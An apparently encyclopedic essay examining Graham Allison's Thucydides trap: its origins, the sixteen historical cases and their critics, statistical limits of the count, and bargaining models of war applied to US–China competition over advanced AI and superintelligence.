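# The Thucydides trap and its use in arguments about US–China AI rivalry

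## What Allison claimed and where the idea came from

The Thucydides trap is the claim that war is likely, though not inevitable, when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling power. A ruling power is the leading state in a region or the world, and a rising power is a state whose strength is growing fast enough to threaten that position. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard University, made the term famous. He bases the claim on sixteen rivalries since the late 15th century, twelve of which ended in war. Allison sees the United States as today's ruling power and China as the rising power.

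The name comes from Thucydides, an Athenian historian and general who lived through the Peloponnesian War (431–404 BC). Athens and Sparta had fought on the same side against Persia earlier in the fifth century BC. Over the following fifty years Athens grew into a rich naval power, while Sparta remained the leading land power of southern Greece. The two cities and their allies then went to war with each other. Sparta won, but the war ruined both cities. Thucydides wrote that "the rise of Athens and the fear that this instilled in Sparta" had "made war inevitable".

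Allison finds two variables in that sentence. In a 2017 Carnegie Council interview, *Graham Allison on "Destined for War"*, he described the change in relative strength as objective and the two sides' perceptions of it as subjective. He put most weight on the perceptions of the ruling power, whose leaders grow insecure and act on that insecurity. He takes "inevitable" as deliberate exaggeration for "likely". Others, including Misenheimer (2019) in *Thucydides' Other "Traps"*, object to this reading of Thucydides.

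### From a Cold War lecture to a book about China

The phrase is older than Allison's use of it. Herman Wouk (1980), a novelist and veteran of the Second World War, likened the Cold War to the hostility between Athens and Sparta after they had beaten Persia. In *Sadness and Hope*, a lecture at the US Naval War College, he asked how to "break out of this Thucydidean trap" now that such quarrels could end in nuclear war. By the trap he meant the old habit of rivalry itself, regardless of which side was gaining power.

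Allison (2012) tied the phrase to a shift in power in *Thucydides's Trap Has Been Sprung in the Pacific*, a Financial Times article. He argued that China's assertiveness in the South China Sea and around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, mattered mainly as a sign of things to come. He expected China to have the world's largest economy soon and to want to revise rules that others had written. In an early count, which Open to Debate quotes from The National Interest, he identified 15 rivalries since 1500 that involved such a shift in power, 11 of which ended in war.

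By September 2015, when The Atlantic published Allison's essay *The Thucydides Trap*, the count was 12 wars in 16 cases. A team he led at Harvard's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs had compiled the list, known as the case file. Much of the essay concerns the speed of China's growth. Measured by what money buys in each country, China's economy grew from 10 percent the size of America's in 1980 to 101 percent in 2014. At market exchange rates, it rose from 7 to 60 percent, which leaves the United States well ahead. The book *Destined for War* followed in 2017.

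Political scientists had worked on the same problem for decades. In his 1958 textbook *World Politics*, A. F. K. Organski set out what became power transition theory. He described the international system as a pyramid with one dominant state at the top, and argued that peace is safest when that state is far ahead, contrary to the older idea that an even balance of power keeps the peace. In his theory, the danger comes when a challenger dissatisfied with the existing order catches up, and the challenger is more likely to be the attacker. Organski and Jacek Kugler published early statistical tests in *The War Ledger* (1980), which H-Diplo/ISSF (2020), a scholarly review forum, cites alongside Allison's book.

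Allison grants that his idea is not original. Defense Priorities, a US think tank, notes that he shares the power transition theorists' belief that the decline of leading states and the rise of new ones is a major source of war. Unlike them, he gives the ruling power's fear as much weight as the challenger's ambition, and he holds that either side may strike first. He also makes no prediction about timing, since he sees danger while the challenger is catching up, at parity, and after it has gone ahead. This makes his claim harder to test than Organski's, because two countries passing through parity in peace would not count against it.

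### How strain turns into war

Allison's account starts with a country growing stronger. Its leaders come to think that their interests deserve more weight and that they should have more say. They regard existing arrangements, which others made without them, as an attempt to hold them down. The ruling power's leaders believe these arrangements let the newcomer prosper, so its demands seem to them ungrateful, and then threatening.

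Diplomacy can fail even when leaders on both sides want it to work. *Perspectives on China's Rise* (2018), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, reports that in the book's account, Athenian and Spartan leaders made conciliatory gestures and tried to reason with radicals at home, but failed because of "interests, fear, and honor". Roughly, interest covers the security and advantages each side wants to keep or gain, fear is the ruling power's dread of losing its place, and honour is each side's idea of the respect it is owed. A compromise that satisfies both sides' interests can still fail over honour. In a later paper for the Aspen Strategy Group, *The U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, Allison regrouped these causes as material reality, psychology and politics. By politics he meant the rule that nobody competing for national leadership should let a rival look tougher on security.

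Both powers meanwhile look for allies, who add strength but also bring their own quarrels. When Corinth and Corcyra, two second-rank Greek cities, fought each other, Sparta felt bound to help Corinth and Athens felt bound to help Corcyra. In a 2017 Carnegie Council talk, *Destined for War*, Allison said that the ordinary friction between the two main powers need not produce a war. The danger, he said, is that a third party does something one power feels obliged to answer, and the other power then feels obliged to respond. The incident can be a minor one that governments would have contained if relations had not already been strained.

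His main illustration is Britain and Germany before 1914. According to the Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, Germany's share of world manufacturing rose from 4.8 percent in 1860 to 14.8 percent in 1913, while Britain's fell from 19.9 to 13.6 percent. Kaiser Wilhelm II wanted Germany to be a world power, and in the 1890s Admiral Alfred Tirpitz set out to build a navy that could rival Britain's. The Germans hoped the fleet would earn them British respect, but Britain outbuilt Germany and moved closer to France and Russia.

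In a memorandum dated 1 January 1907, Eyre Crowe, the Foreign Office's chief Germany watcher, considered what lay behind the hostility. Allison follows Henry Kissinger's reading of Crowe's answer, which is that German capability mattered more than German conduct, because a Germany with naval supremacy as well as the strongest army on the continent would endanger Britain whatever Berlin intended. If that is right, friendly assurances are of little use. Wilhelm gave one at Edward VII's funeral in 1910, when he told Theodore Roosevelt that war with Britain was unthinkable because "I ADORE ENGLAND!" He also told Roosevelt that he would not consider a pause in the naval race.

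Four years later a Serbian nationalist murdered the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and the alliances drew the other powers into war. The details complicate the war's use as an example of the trap. Germany gave Austria-Hungary, its one dependable ally, a free hand largely out of fear of Russia. Observers expected the Russian army to outnumber Germany's by three to one by 1917, and new railways, built with French money, were cutting Russian mobilisation time to two weeks, where German planners had assumed six. Many in Berlin therefore favoured preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker relative to its rival later. So on the Belfer Center's own account, fear of a rising Russia pushed Germany into war, while fear of a rising Germany helps explain why Britain joined. The case file's entry nonetheless lists Russia as a supporter of the ruling power.

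### The sixteen cases

Allison's team searched general histories and political-science surveys for contests since 1500 between a major rising power and a major ruling power, recorded every one it found, and compared specialist accounts of each. Where historians disagreed, the team used *The New Cambridge Modern History* to decide. The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* defines war as a military conflict with at least 1,000 deaths a year. The team set no such threshold for "rise" and "rule"; it followed historians' ordinary use of the words and concedes that there is no agreed measure of national power. Leadership could be regional, or limited to one domain such as the sea.

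| Period | Ruling power | Rising power | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late 15th century | Portugal | Spain | No war |
| First half of 16th century | France | Hapsburgs | War: Hapsburg–Valois Wars (1519–59) |
| 16th and 17th centuries | Hapsburgs | Ottoman Empire | War: Ottoman–Hapsburg wars (between 1526 and 1699) |
| First half of 17th century | Hapsburgs | Sweden | War: Swedish part of the Thirty Years' War (1630–48) |
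| Mid-to-late 17th century | Dutch Republic | England | War: Anglo-Dutch Wars (1652–74) |
| Late 17th to mid-18th centuries | France | Great Britain | War: four wars, from the Nine Years' War to the Seven Years' War (1689–1763) |
| Late 18th and early 19th centuries | United Kingdom | France | War: French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars (1792–1815) |
| Mid-19th century | France (land), United Kingdom (sea) | Russia | War: Crimean War (1853–56) |
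| Mid-19th century | France | Germany | War: Franco-Prussian War (1870–71) |
| Late 19th and early 20th centuries | China and Russia | Japan | War: Sino-Japanese War (1894–95), Russo-Japanese War (1904–05) |
| Early 20th century | United Kingdom | United States | No war |
| Early 20th century | United Kingdom, with France and Russia | Germany | War: First World War (1914–18) |
| Mid-20th century | Soviet Union, France, United Kingdom | Germany | War: Second World War (1939–45) |
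| Mid-20th century | United States | Japan | War: Second World War (1941–45) |
| 1940s–1980s | United States | Soviet Union | No war |
| 1990s–present | United Kingdom and France | Germany | No war |

Some reproductions of the table list the US–Soviet case as a cold or proxy war. Allison counts it as no war because the two armies never openly fought each other, although Soviet pilots flew covertly in Korea and the two governments backed opposite sides in several other conflicts. Historians dispute other entries too.

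### Three claims of different strength

People who argue about the trap often have different claims in mind. The most sweeping is that war between a rising and a ruling power is inevitable. Allison denies this and points to the four peaceful cases. He partly blames the misreading on his publisher, who put the question mark at the end of the book's subtitle, which made "Destined for War" read like a forecast.

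Allison thinks war between the United States and China is more likely than not. The 2015 essay draws that conclusion from the historical record, and the Belfer Center's page for *Destined for War* calls war "the most likely outcome" when a rising power threatens a ruling one. In *Graham Allison*, an interview with Tiezzi (2017) for The Diplomat, he said the odds of stumbling into war were "greater than even" if both governments kept doing what they had done for the past 20 years.

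Allison's claim that war is "more likely than not" rests on his count of 16 cases, 12 of which (75 percent) ended in war. But he also agrees with critics that sixteen cases are too few to establish laws or regularities, and says he never meant the list for statistical analysis. There is some tension between these positions. If the frequency is not evidence of the odds, then "more likely than not" is his own judgement about two particular countries. The frequency also depends on which cases are listed. The Belfer Center names fourteen further candidates, seven of which ended in war, and adding them all would give 19 out of 30, or 63 percent. Some of these are rivalries between lesser powers, such as Iran and Iraq, so they are a looser test of the claim.

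The most modest claim is that power shifts raise the risk of war, which can be true even if war remains unlikely in every case. Supporting it with cases would require comparing them with rivals whose relative strength held steady. The case file contains no such rivals, so the claim rests on the reasoning about fear, honour and allies. It also covers only a small share of wars, since Allison's team counts six that fit among the 95 wars between states since 1816 in a standard dataset.

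### How four rivalries stayed peaceful

Portugal and Spain came close to fighting over Columbus's discoveries. Earlier wars had left both crowns short of resources, and both needed the Church's blessing for their legitimacy. Pope Alexander VI drew a line dividing the new lands and backed it with the threat of excommunication. The Portuguese rejected his line, and the two sides moved it west in the Treaty of Tordesillas of 1494. Both rulers respected the pope's authority, which gave them a way to settle the dispute.

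Around 1900, British governments conceded one dispute after another to the United States in the Americas, over Canadian boundaries, fishing rights and the future Panama Canal. The Admiralty also quietly left the US Navy out of its calculation of how many battleships Britain needed. Allison draws the lesson that the British learned to tell vital interests from merely "vested" ones, and gained an ally that helped save them in 1917. They also had little choice, because Germany was arming nearby and no partner was available against the Americans. The prime minister, Lord Salisbury, regretted that Britain had not intervened in the American Civil War, when it could still have reduced the United States to "manageable proportions".

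Nuclear weapons made direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union suicidal, so the two governments competed by other means. Allison sums up what they learned as caution, communication, constraints, compromise and cooperation. In practice this meant a hotline between the capitals, no shooting between uniformed forces, arms control treaties, joint work against the spread of nuclear weapons, and decades of American acceptance of Soviet rule over Eastern Europe. Some of these measures came only after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had shown how close the two countries could come to war.

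After reunification in 1990, Germany reassured its neighbours by tying its economy to theirs and not building an army to match its wealth. The Belfer Center acknowledges that American troops and guarantees made that restraint easier. No outside power could fill that role between Washington and Beijing.

For the United States and China, Allison draws mostly on the British and Cold War examples. In the July 2017 interview, he doubted that the ownership of islands in the South China Sea was a vital American interest, and was open to trading limits on US exercises with South Korea for limits on North Korean missile tests. He expects painful adjustments from both sides. In the Aspen paper, written about three years after he finished the book, he had collected nine possible "avenues of escape" but was not ready to commit fully to any of them.

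## Do the Peloponnesian War and the sixteen cases support the claim?

Allison's argument combines a reading of Thucydides, a list of rivalries and an inference from that list to the present. The reading matters less to the argument than the trap's name suggests. The Peloponnesian War is not one of the sixteen cases, so the count of twelve wars would not change if Allison had misread Thucydides.

### Did Thucydides describe a trap?

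Part of the dispute is about translation. In the version Allison quotes, the rise of Athens and Sparta's fear "made war inevitable". *Thucydides and the Tragedy of Athens* (Maurer, 2017) quotes a version in which Athenian power "terrified the Spartans and forced them into war". The Greek verb means "to compel", which implies heavy pressure on Sparta but not that nobody could have prevented the war. Misenheimer, a US diplomat, argues that wars typically begin when national leaders consider their options and reject the peaceful ones. He welcomes the attention Allison has drawn to Thucydides, but concludes that the trap fails "as a heuristic device or predictive tool".

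Donald Kagan, a Yale historian who wrote four volumes on the war, argued that Athenian power stopped growing after a treaty with Sparta in 446–445 BC, and that poor decisions in the 430s restarted the conflict. The treaty, meant to last thirty years, had ended an earlier war caused partly by Athens's rapid growth after the Persian Wars. Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist, used Kagan's argument against Allison in a 2017 commentary, *The Kindleberger Trap*. The objection is serious but not decisive. In 433 BC Athens allied with Corcyra, which had one of the three largest fleets in Greece, so the Spartans had some reason to expect Athens to grow stronger even if it had not done so recently.

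Scholars disagree about whether the Spartans acted out of fear. Waldron, in *There is no Thucydides Trap*, follows Kagan in saying that they did not want war. Corinth taunted them into it against the advice of their king, Archidamus. Even then, Archidamus asked the Athenians only to withdraw an embargo on Megara, a small neighbouring state, and they refused. Thucydides recorded these quarrels too, but thought the real cause was fear, though the Spartans did not admit it. According to Foot, in Jackson's *Book Review Roundtable*, Thucydides gave no direct evidence of this fear and did not weigh it against other explanations. This is a little harsh, because in Thucydides' account Sthenelaidas, the magistrate who called the vote for war, urged the assembly not to let Athens grow greater. But he composed many of the speeches himself, so this one may reflect Thucydides' own view more than Sparta's.

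Platias and Trigkas (2021), in *Unravelling the Thucydides' Trap*, dispute Allison's account of how such wars start, in which two governments that would both prefer peace lose control of events. They argue that Thucydides focuses mostly on publicly debated strategic choices made by adversaries with conflicting aims, and describes no such loss of control. They accept that accidental escalation is a real danger in a US–China crisis, but deny that it caused the Peloponnesian War.

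In *Restoring Thucydides*, Andrew Novo and Jay Parker doubt that Greece had two dominant powers. According to NDU Press (2021), they argue that Sparta had the largest territory and attracted allies, but that its population, economy and form of government kept it from dominating Greece. If they are right, Sparta is a weak example of a ruling power. They also fault Allison for giving too little weight to the decisions of leaders on both sides.

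Allison concedes a good deal in his reply. He has always taken "inevitable" as exaggeration, and as Foot points out, his book ends by stressing the choices that Pericles and the Athenians made "of their own free will". He writes that different choices would have produced different results. Platias (2026) takes a similar position in *What Thucydides Teaches Us About Great-Power Rivalry*: "Structural pressures may push states towards confrontation. But leaders choose." How much the shift in power explains is still disputed, and evidence from one ancient war cannot settle the question.

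### Which rivalries belong on the list?

The Belfer Center responds to the charge of biased selection by saying that its team looked for every case and did not take a sample. It quotes a handbook's view that with a complete set "standard issues of selection bias do not arise". This is correct only if the list is complete, and the team was still looking for more cases. The team also searched books about the rise and fall of great powers, where a rivalry that ended quietly is easy to miss.

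Allison's list of cases changed between his 2015 essay and the book. MacDougall (2017), in a review essay for the journal *Parameters*, compared the two tables and found that one peaceful case, Portugal and Spain, had replaced another, the Soviet Union and Japan in the 1970s and 1980s. The total stayed at twelve wars in sixteen cases, but the number of cases since 1945, all of them peaceful, fell from three to two.

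Foot would add the United States and Japan as a case. Japan had the world's second-largest economy and alarmed many Americans from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. In 1990, about 68 percent of Americans thought Japan's economy was a greater threat than the Soviet military. The two governments responded by reviewing their defence policies and tightening their alliance. Graduate students and faculty at New York University repeated the Harvard exercise and found 21 cases, then set aside three as dynastic or religious conflicts with little bearing on the United States and China.

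Nye objects that nobody has settled what counts as a case. Britain let Prussia create a powerful German Empire in 1871, and fought Germany in 1914. This could be counted as one long rivalry that ended in war, or as two cases, a peaceful transition followed by a war. It is also unclear which country was the ruling power in 1914. Foot cites the political scientist Steve Chan, who noted that the United States had overtaken Britain as the largest economy by the 1870s. By that measure, Germany was catching up with the second-largest power.

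### Do the wars fit the story?

Waldron argues that the wars contradict the claim. Japan was the rising power in 1904, when it made a surprise attack on Russia's fleet, and it did the same to the United States in 1941. Germany was plainly rising in the 1930s, and the threatened powers could not form an alliance against it. These examples show that Allison's cases seldom resemble his account of Sparta, though they do not refute him, because he holds that either side may strike first.

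Based on the Belfer Center's own summaries, the rising power attacked or declared war first in about eight of the twelve cases, counting only the first war in cases that contain several. The exceptions are Francis I of France in 1521, Louis XIV in 1688, Britain and France in the Crimean War, and Napoleon III in 1870. Louis XIV is a weak exception because his army crossed the Rhine before Britain had joined his enemies. This count fits Organski's older theory, in which the dissatisfied challenger is more likely to attack, better than it fits the idea of a frightened ruling power.

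France in 1870 comes closest to that picture. Prussia had overtaken French iron and steel production within ten years, and Napoleon III went to war while he still thought he could win. Yet Otto von Bismarck, Prussia's chief minister, wanted and provoked the war because it would bring the southern German states to his side. MacDougall asks whether this can be called a trap when war served Bismarck's main aim. It was a trap for France, because the war brought about the German superiority that Napoleon III had hoped to prevent.

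The First World War is the most contested case, and the one Allison considers most like the present. Lawrence Freedman, a British historian of strategy, attributes it mainly to the dispute between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, which their allies Germany and Russia mismanaged. Nye adds Germany's fear of Russia and Austria-Hungary's fear of Slavic nationalism. Maurer thinks Allison pays too little attention to Germany's plan of attack, since Britain's Liberal government could not decide what to do until the German army marched through Belgium.

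The Belfer Center argues that Germany's rivalries with Britain and Russia were both Thucydides traps, and that together they turned a Balkan conflict into a continental war. This is plausible, but it makes the claim harder to test, because Germany is the rising power against Britain and the established power against Russia. When half a dozen great powers are growing at different speeds, an analyst can find a rising power and a ruling power in almost any large war.

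### What twelve in sixteen says about the odds

Suppose the sixteen cases were independent draws from one large population of rivalries. The Wilson interval, a standard margin of error for proportions, gives the range of underlying war rates reasonably compatible with the count. For *w* wars in *n* cases, its limits are (*w* + *z*²/2 ± *z*√(*w*(*n* − *w*)/*n* + *z*²/4)) / (*n* + *z*²), where *z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. With twelve wars in sixteen cases, the range runs from about 51 to 90 percent, so even on this generous assumption the true rate could be barely above half.

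The cases are not independent, however. The Hapsburgs appear in three consecutive cases, and Germany is the rising power in four. Some cases also helped to cause others. For example, after Charles V defeated him, Francis I sought an alliance with the Ottoman sultan Suleiman, whose wars with the Hapsburgs are the next entry. Because the cases are linked, they contain less information than sixteen independent ones would, so the real uncertainty is wider.

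The result also depends on how one treats the disputed cases, so the table shows it under several choices that a reasonable historian could defend. The "three disputed cases" are Japan's wars with China and Russia, the First World War, and Japan's war with the United States.

| Treatment | Count | Share | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The book's list | 12 of 16 | 75% | 51–90% |
| Cold War counted as a war, because of Soviet pilots in Korea | 13 of 16 | 81% | 57–93% |
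| Two peaceful cases added: Soviet Union–Japan and United States–Japan | 12 of 18 | 67% | 44–84% |
| Three disputed cases kept, but counted as wars the trap did not cause | 9 of 16 | 56% | 33–77% |
| Both of the last two changes | 9 of 18 | 50% | 29–71% |

Allison replies to such exercises in "Seven Straw Men", an appendix to his book, where he says he meant to explore a phenomenon, not to supply statisticians with data. Hanania, in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, finds this evasive, because Allison bases his claim that war is "more likely than not" on the same list. The objection is fair, since the table shows how much that claim depends on a few entries.

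### The missing comparison

The main problem is that the case file includes no rivals whose relative strength stayed steady, and a longer list of the same kind would not fix this. Without that comparison, twelve wars in sixteen cases could mean that a shift in power triples the risk of war, if steady rivals fought in a quarter of cases, or that it adds nothing to the risk, if they also fought in three quarters.

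The length of some cases makes this problem worse. The entry for France and Britain, for example, covers four wars between 1689 and 1763. If two rivals had a constant 3 percent chance of going to war each year, regardless of which was growing faster, the chance of at least one war over 50 years would be 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78 percent. Ordinary hostility over a long period could therefore produce a record like Allison's. This possibility is realistic because European great powers fought one another in most years of the 16th and 17th centuries.

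Twelve of the book's fourteen cases from before 1945 ended in war, but neither of the two later cases did. If the chance of war were still three in four, two peaceful outcomes in a row would happen about 6 percent of the time. Putting the Soviet Union and Japan back on the list would lower that to under 2 percent. Hanania points to other power shifts since 1945 that did not lead to war, such as China's growth relative to Japan and Russia.

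This is some evidence that the old rate no longer applies, but two or three cases cannot prove it. A record of no wars in two cases is consistent with any underlying rate up to about 66 percent, and the Cuban missile crisis could have ended differently. The reasons for the peace matter more than the number of peaceful cases. According to Maurer, Allison acknowledges that nuclear weapons and economic interdependence make war less attractive. MacDougall asks whether analogies from before the nuclear age still apply. If they do not, most of the sixteen cases no longer count as evidence; otherwise, Allison needs to explain why leaders who know they could lose whole cities would behave like those of 1870.

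### Powers that have peaked

Hal Brands and Michael Beckley, two American foreign policy scholars, proposed a different explanation in Foreign Policy in 2021. A rising country has good reason to wait, since it will be stronger later. It becomes dangerous when its growth slows or its rivals unite against it, and its leaders decide to take what they can while they still can. In their view, the most dangerous path is "a long rise followed by the prospect of a sharp decline". They argue that several of Allison's cases follow this pattern, including the wars of 1904, 1914 and 1941.

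The 1941 case fits best of the three. Japan depended on imported oil, rubber and scrap iron, and American sanctions were cutting off its supplies. The oil embargo of August 1941 left its leaders to choose between giving up their conquests and fighting soon. That December, Japan's ambassador told Washington that his people thought it "preferable to fight rather than to yield to pressure". But the United States had largely caused the decline that Japan's leaders feared. Containment meant to restrain a rising power can produce the desperation that Brands and Beckley describe.

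Germany in 1914 fits in part. Its military prospects against Russia were getting worse and its leaders felt encircled, but its economy had not stalled.

The Russo-Japanese War is the hardest case to place. According to the Belfer Center, Japan's output almost tripled between 1885 and 1899, and its navy nearly tripled its personnel in the decade after 1895, so Japan does not look like a country past its peak. Russia fits the pattern better, since a slump around 1900 ended its industrial boom just as it was occupying Manchuria. The slump could help explain why Russia would not leave, but it was Japan that attacked, and Japan was rising fast.

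The peaking account also needs a comparison group. The Soviet economy stagnated in the 1980s and Japan's in the 1990s, and neither country attacked its rivals. The peaking account's main advantage over Allison's claim is that it is more specific about timing. If China keeps growing steadily, Allison would expect the danger to persist, while Brands and Beckley would expect Beijing to be patient. They think a slowing China is the greater risk.

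### Does the pattern hold in East Asia?

Most of the sixteen cases come from Europe. David Kang and Xinru Ma objected to this in a 2018 article subtitled *Thucydides Didn't Live in East Asia*. According to Platias and Trigkas, Kang and Ma argue that East Asian states managed changes of leadership peacefully, for reasons specific to their culture. Platias and Trigkas reject this argument because they do not believe that different civilisations need different theories of power.

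East Asian history does not clearly favour either side. China was so much larger than its neighbours that for long periods it had no near-equal to fear, and rebellion brought down several of its dynasties. But Japan invaded Korea in 1592 as a first step towards conquering Ming China. The Manchus, a rising power to the north-east, fought the Ming from 1618 and took Beijing in 1644, soon after Chinese rebels captured it. A list drawn from East Asia would probably contain fewer cases than a European one, but some of them would still have ended in war.

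The objection weakens any claim to a general law. The pattern appears mainly among European monarchies that were similar in size, close together and often at war, and those conditions may explain it as much as changes in relative strength do. Maurer counters with a Chinese government study of nine rising powers, *The Rise of the Great Powers*, which found lessons for a peaceful rise even though every country it covered had gone to war. But like Allison's list, the study looked only at countries that rose.

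### What is left of the claim

Thucydides did hold that fear of growing power was the deepest cause of the Peloponnesian War, and Allison is right to cite him for that, but Thucydides' account does not support the idea that neither side chose the war. The sixteen cases give good evidence that fear of being weaker later has led governments to go to war, most clearly France in 1870 and Germany in 1914. They do not provide usable odds of war between the United States and China, and without a comparison group they cannot show how much a shift in power raises the risk.

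This leaves the most modest form of the claim, that a rivalry "can erupt into war" when an established power thinks its position will weaken over time (Porter 2022). The sixteen cases cannot show whether this happens often enough to justify Allison's "more likely than not".

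## Why a shift in power could cause war, and what AI changes

The sixteen cases don't give usable odds of war, so Allison's claim depends heavily on the reasoning behind it. That reasoning starts with the question of why governments go to war at all. War damages both sides, so two governments that could foresee its likely result would do better to agree on that result without fighting. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) argued that rational leaders would miss such a deal for essentially two reasons.

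One possible cause of war is private information that each side has reason to hide or exaggerate. Fearon recounts that before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side an even chance if it attacked at once. These estimates add up to far more than 100 percent, and Russia refused compromises that it might have accepted had it judged Japan's strength more accurately. Japan could not correct the mistake, because the Russians would have dismissed boasts about its army, and revealing its plan of attack would have ruined the plan.

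The other is the commitment problem. A state that will be stronger tomorrow cannot credibly promise today not to use that strength, because no court or police force can enforce the promise. This can cause war even when both sides know each other's strength and intentions perfectly. Leaders would face this problem even without the insecurity that Allison stresses.

### A two-period example

Powell (2006) showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one round to the next is larger than what the two sides stand to gain by not fighting.

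Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow. The declining state would win a war with probability *p*₁ today and *p*₂ tomorrow, and the winner of a war today takes both prizes. War reduces the declining state's total payoff by *c*₁ and the rising state's by *c*₂.

If the declining state fights today, it can expect 2*p*₁ − *c*₁. To prevent this, the rising state can offer all of today's prize, worth 1. It has less to offer for tomorrow, because by then it could expect (1 − *p*₂) − *c*₂ from fighting, and nobody would believe a promise to accept less. At most *p*₂ + *c*₂ remains for the declining state, so the best peace it can count on is worth 1 + *p*₂ + *c*₂. No peaceful bargain exists if war is worth more than that, which happens when:

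*p*₁ − *p*₂ > (1 − *p*₁) + *c*₁ + *c*₂

The left side is the fall in the declining state's chances of winning a war. The right side is what that state can gain from peace, which is the part of today's prize it could not expect to win by fighting plus the war costs that both states avoid.

| Chance of winning, today → tomorrow | Combined costs | Fall | Threshold | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
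| 0.8 → 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | War |
| 0.8 → 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | A bargain exists |
| 0.8 → 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | War |
| 0.8 → 0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | A bargain exists |
| 0.4 → 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | A bargain exists |

If the combined costs exceed 1, as they plausibly would in a nuclear war, no shift in power is large enough to rule out a bargain. But this condition can understate the risk of war, because it assumes that the rising state will concede everything it credibly can. Governments may also fail to reach a bargain that exists.

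In the last row, the weaker state has no reason to fight even though it expects to lose all its remaining power. This result depends on the model having only two periods. When Powell lets patient states bargain indefinitely, war follows if Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where Δ is the fall in the declining state's chance of winning and *d* is the share of the prize that fighting destroys. A state whose chance was about to fall from 0.4 to 0 would then fight if war destroyed less than about 29 percent of the prize. If war would destroy more than half of the prize, no shift in power is large enough to cause it.

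### What AI might change

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two reasons to superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The post treats the commitment problem as the more dangerous of the two. Superintelligence could make the shift in power very large.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of advantage. With AI-enabled cyberweapons or drones, a state might subdue its rivals while their nuclear deterrents remained intact. A "strategic monopoly" would remove the deterrents as well, for instance by revealing every hidden submarine and mobile launcher, or by stopping any missile fired in reply. Such a monopoly would be a decisive advantage, a lead so large that rivals can no longer resist or deter the leader. It would bring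 *p*₂ in the example close to zero.

The speed of the shift also matters, because a slow one gives the two sides time to renegotiate. *超越“修昔底德陷阱”?* ("Beyond the 'Thucydides Trap'?"), a journal article from Fudan University in Shanghai (Cai, 2025), argues that AI could shift power significantly within a few years instead of decades, because a leading country can reinvest its advantage in computing power, data and better models. If AI systems also speed up AI research, the lead could grow even faster.

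Governments may also disagree more about who is ahead. Cold War governments could count warheads and launchers by satellite and check the numbers through treaties. Outsiders cannot measure an AI model's abilities in the same way, and Cai expects both sides to overreact to incomplete information. But data centres are easy to see. A government may therefore have to decide whether to act when it knows that a rival has a huge project but not whether the project is close to succeeding.

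AI might also ease the commitment problem. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions the possibility that advanced AI could help monitor arms control agreements and let countries make binding commitments. A rising state could then credibly promise its rival more than *p*₂ + *c*₂ for tomorrow. But both governments would first have to trust the system that enforced the promise.

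### Who is rising?

Allison applied his framework to AI in "The Clash of AI Superpowers", a 2020 article in The National Interest, and in *The National Insecurity of AI*, which the Belfer Center published in 2024. Rendall and colleagues cite the two texts together when they quote him as placing AI "at the forefront of the fiercest Thucydidean rivalry history has ever seen" and as saying that the United States "can compete—and win". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) lists *The Path to AI Arms Control*, which Allison wrote with Henry Kissinger in 2023, among works that consider international cooperation necessary. Rivals can compete and negotiate limits at the same time, as the Cold War showed. But Allison himself says that a rising power's leaders resent attempts to hold them down, so an American campaign to win carries some of the risk of war he warns about.

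It is less clear which country is rising in AI. Cai cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve report that put the US share of the world's high-end AI computing power at about 74 percent and China's at about 14 percent. In 2024, private AI investment was $109.1 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. Yet the gap between the two countries' best models on major benchmarks shrank from more than ten percentage points in 2023 to almost nothing by the end of 2024.

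In the model, the danger of war comes from a side that expects its chances to be worse later, whether or not it leads now. Both governments have some reason to expect this. In Cai's account, Americans fear that their lead is shrinking, while China fears that export controls and alliances will keep it permanently in second place.

**If China is catching up**, the United States is the ruling power and China the rising one, as in Allison's account, and the question is whether the United States would attack to stay ahead. It has faced a similar choice before. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 and China in 1964, and the United States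 attacked neither. In both cases, a large shift in power was coming and the rival did not yet have nuclear weapons. China has them now, so an American attack over AI would be far more dangerous than the ones the United States decided against.

It is also uncertain whether China is trying to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that it is, and note that much of the lobbying for a race comes from the American technology industry. They add that China may feel compelled to join if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way.

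**If the United States is about to pull away**, the ruling power is the one growing stronger, and China is the declining state in the model, even if its economy is still growing. This is no longer the Thucydides trap as Allison defines it, because nobody is threatening to displace the ruling power, but it is still a commitment problem. Washington could promise not to use a decisive advantage against China, but nothing would force it to keep the promise once it had the advantage. China's position would be closer to Japan's in 1941 than to Sparta's, since Japan was weaker than the United States and its leaders expected it to fall further behind.

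Katzke and Futerman examine this second possibility. For the sake of argument, they accept that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage and that governments know this, as Americans who favour racing assume. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", leading to an "eternal 1991". Chinese leaders who believed him would expect permanent inferiority.

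On these assumptions, they argue, the United States could avoid a serious risk of war in only three ways. China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no Chinese rival to beat. The project might stay secret, but its data centres, energy use and supply chains would probably reveal it. Or China might think it could win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no lead to use for safety work. They also cite a war game in which the countries that had fallen behind regularly turned to military conflict.

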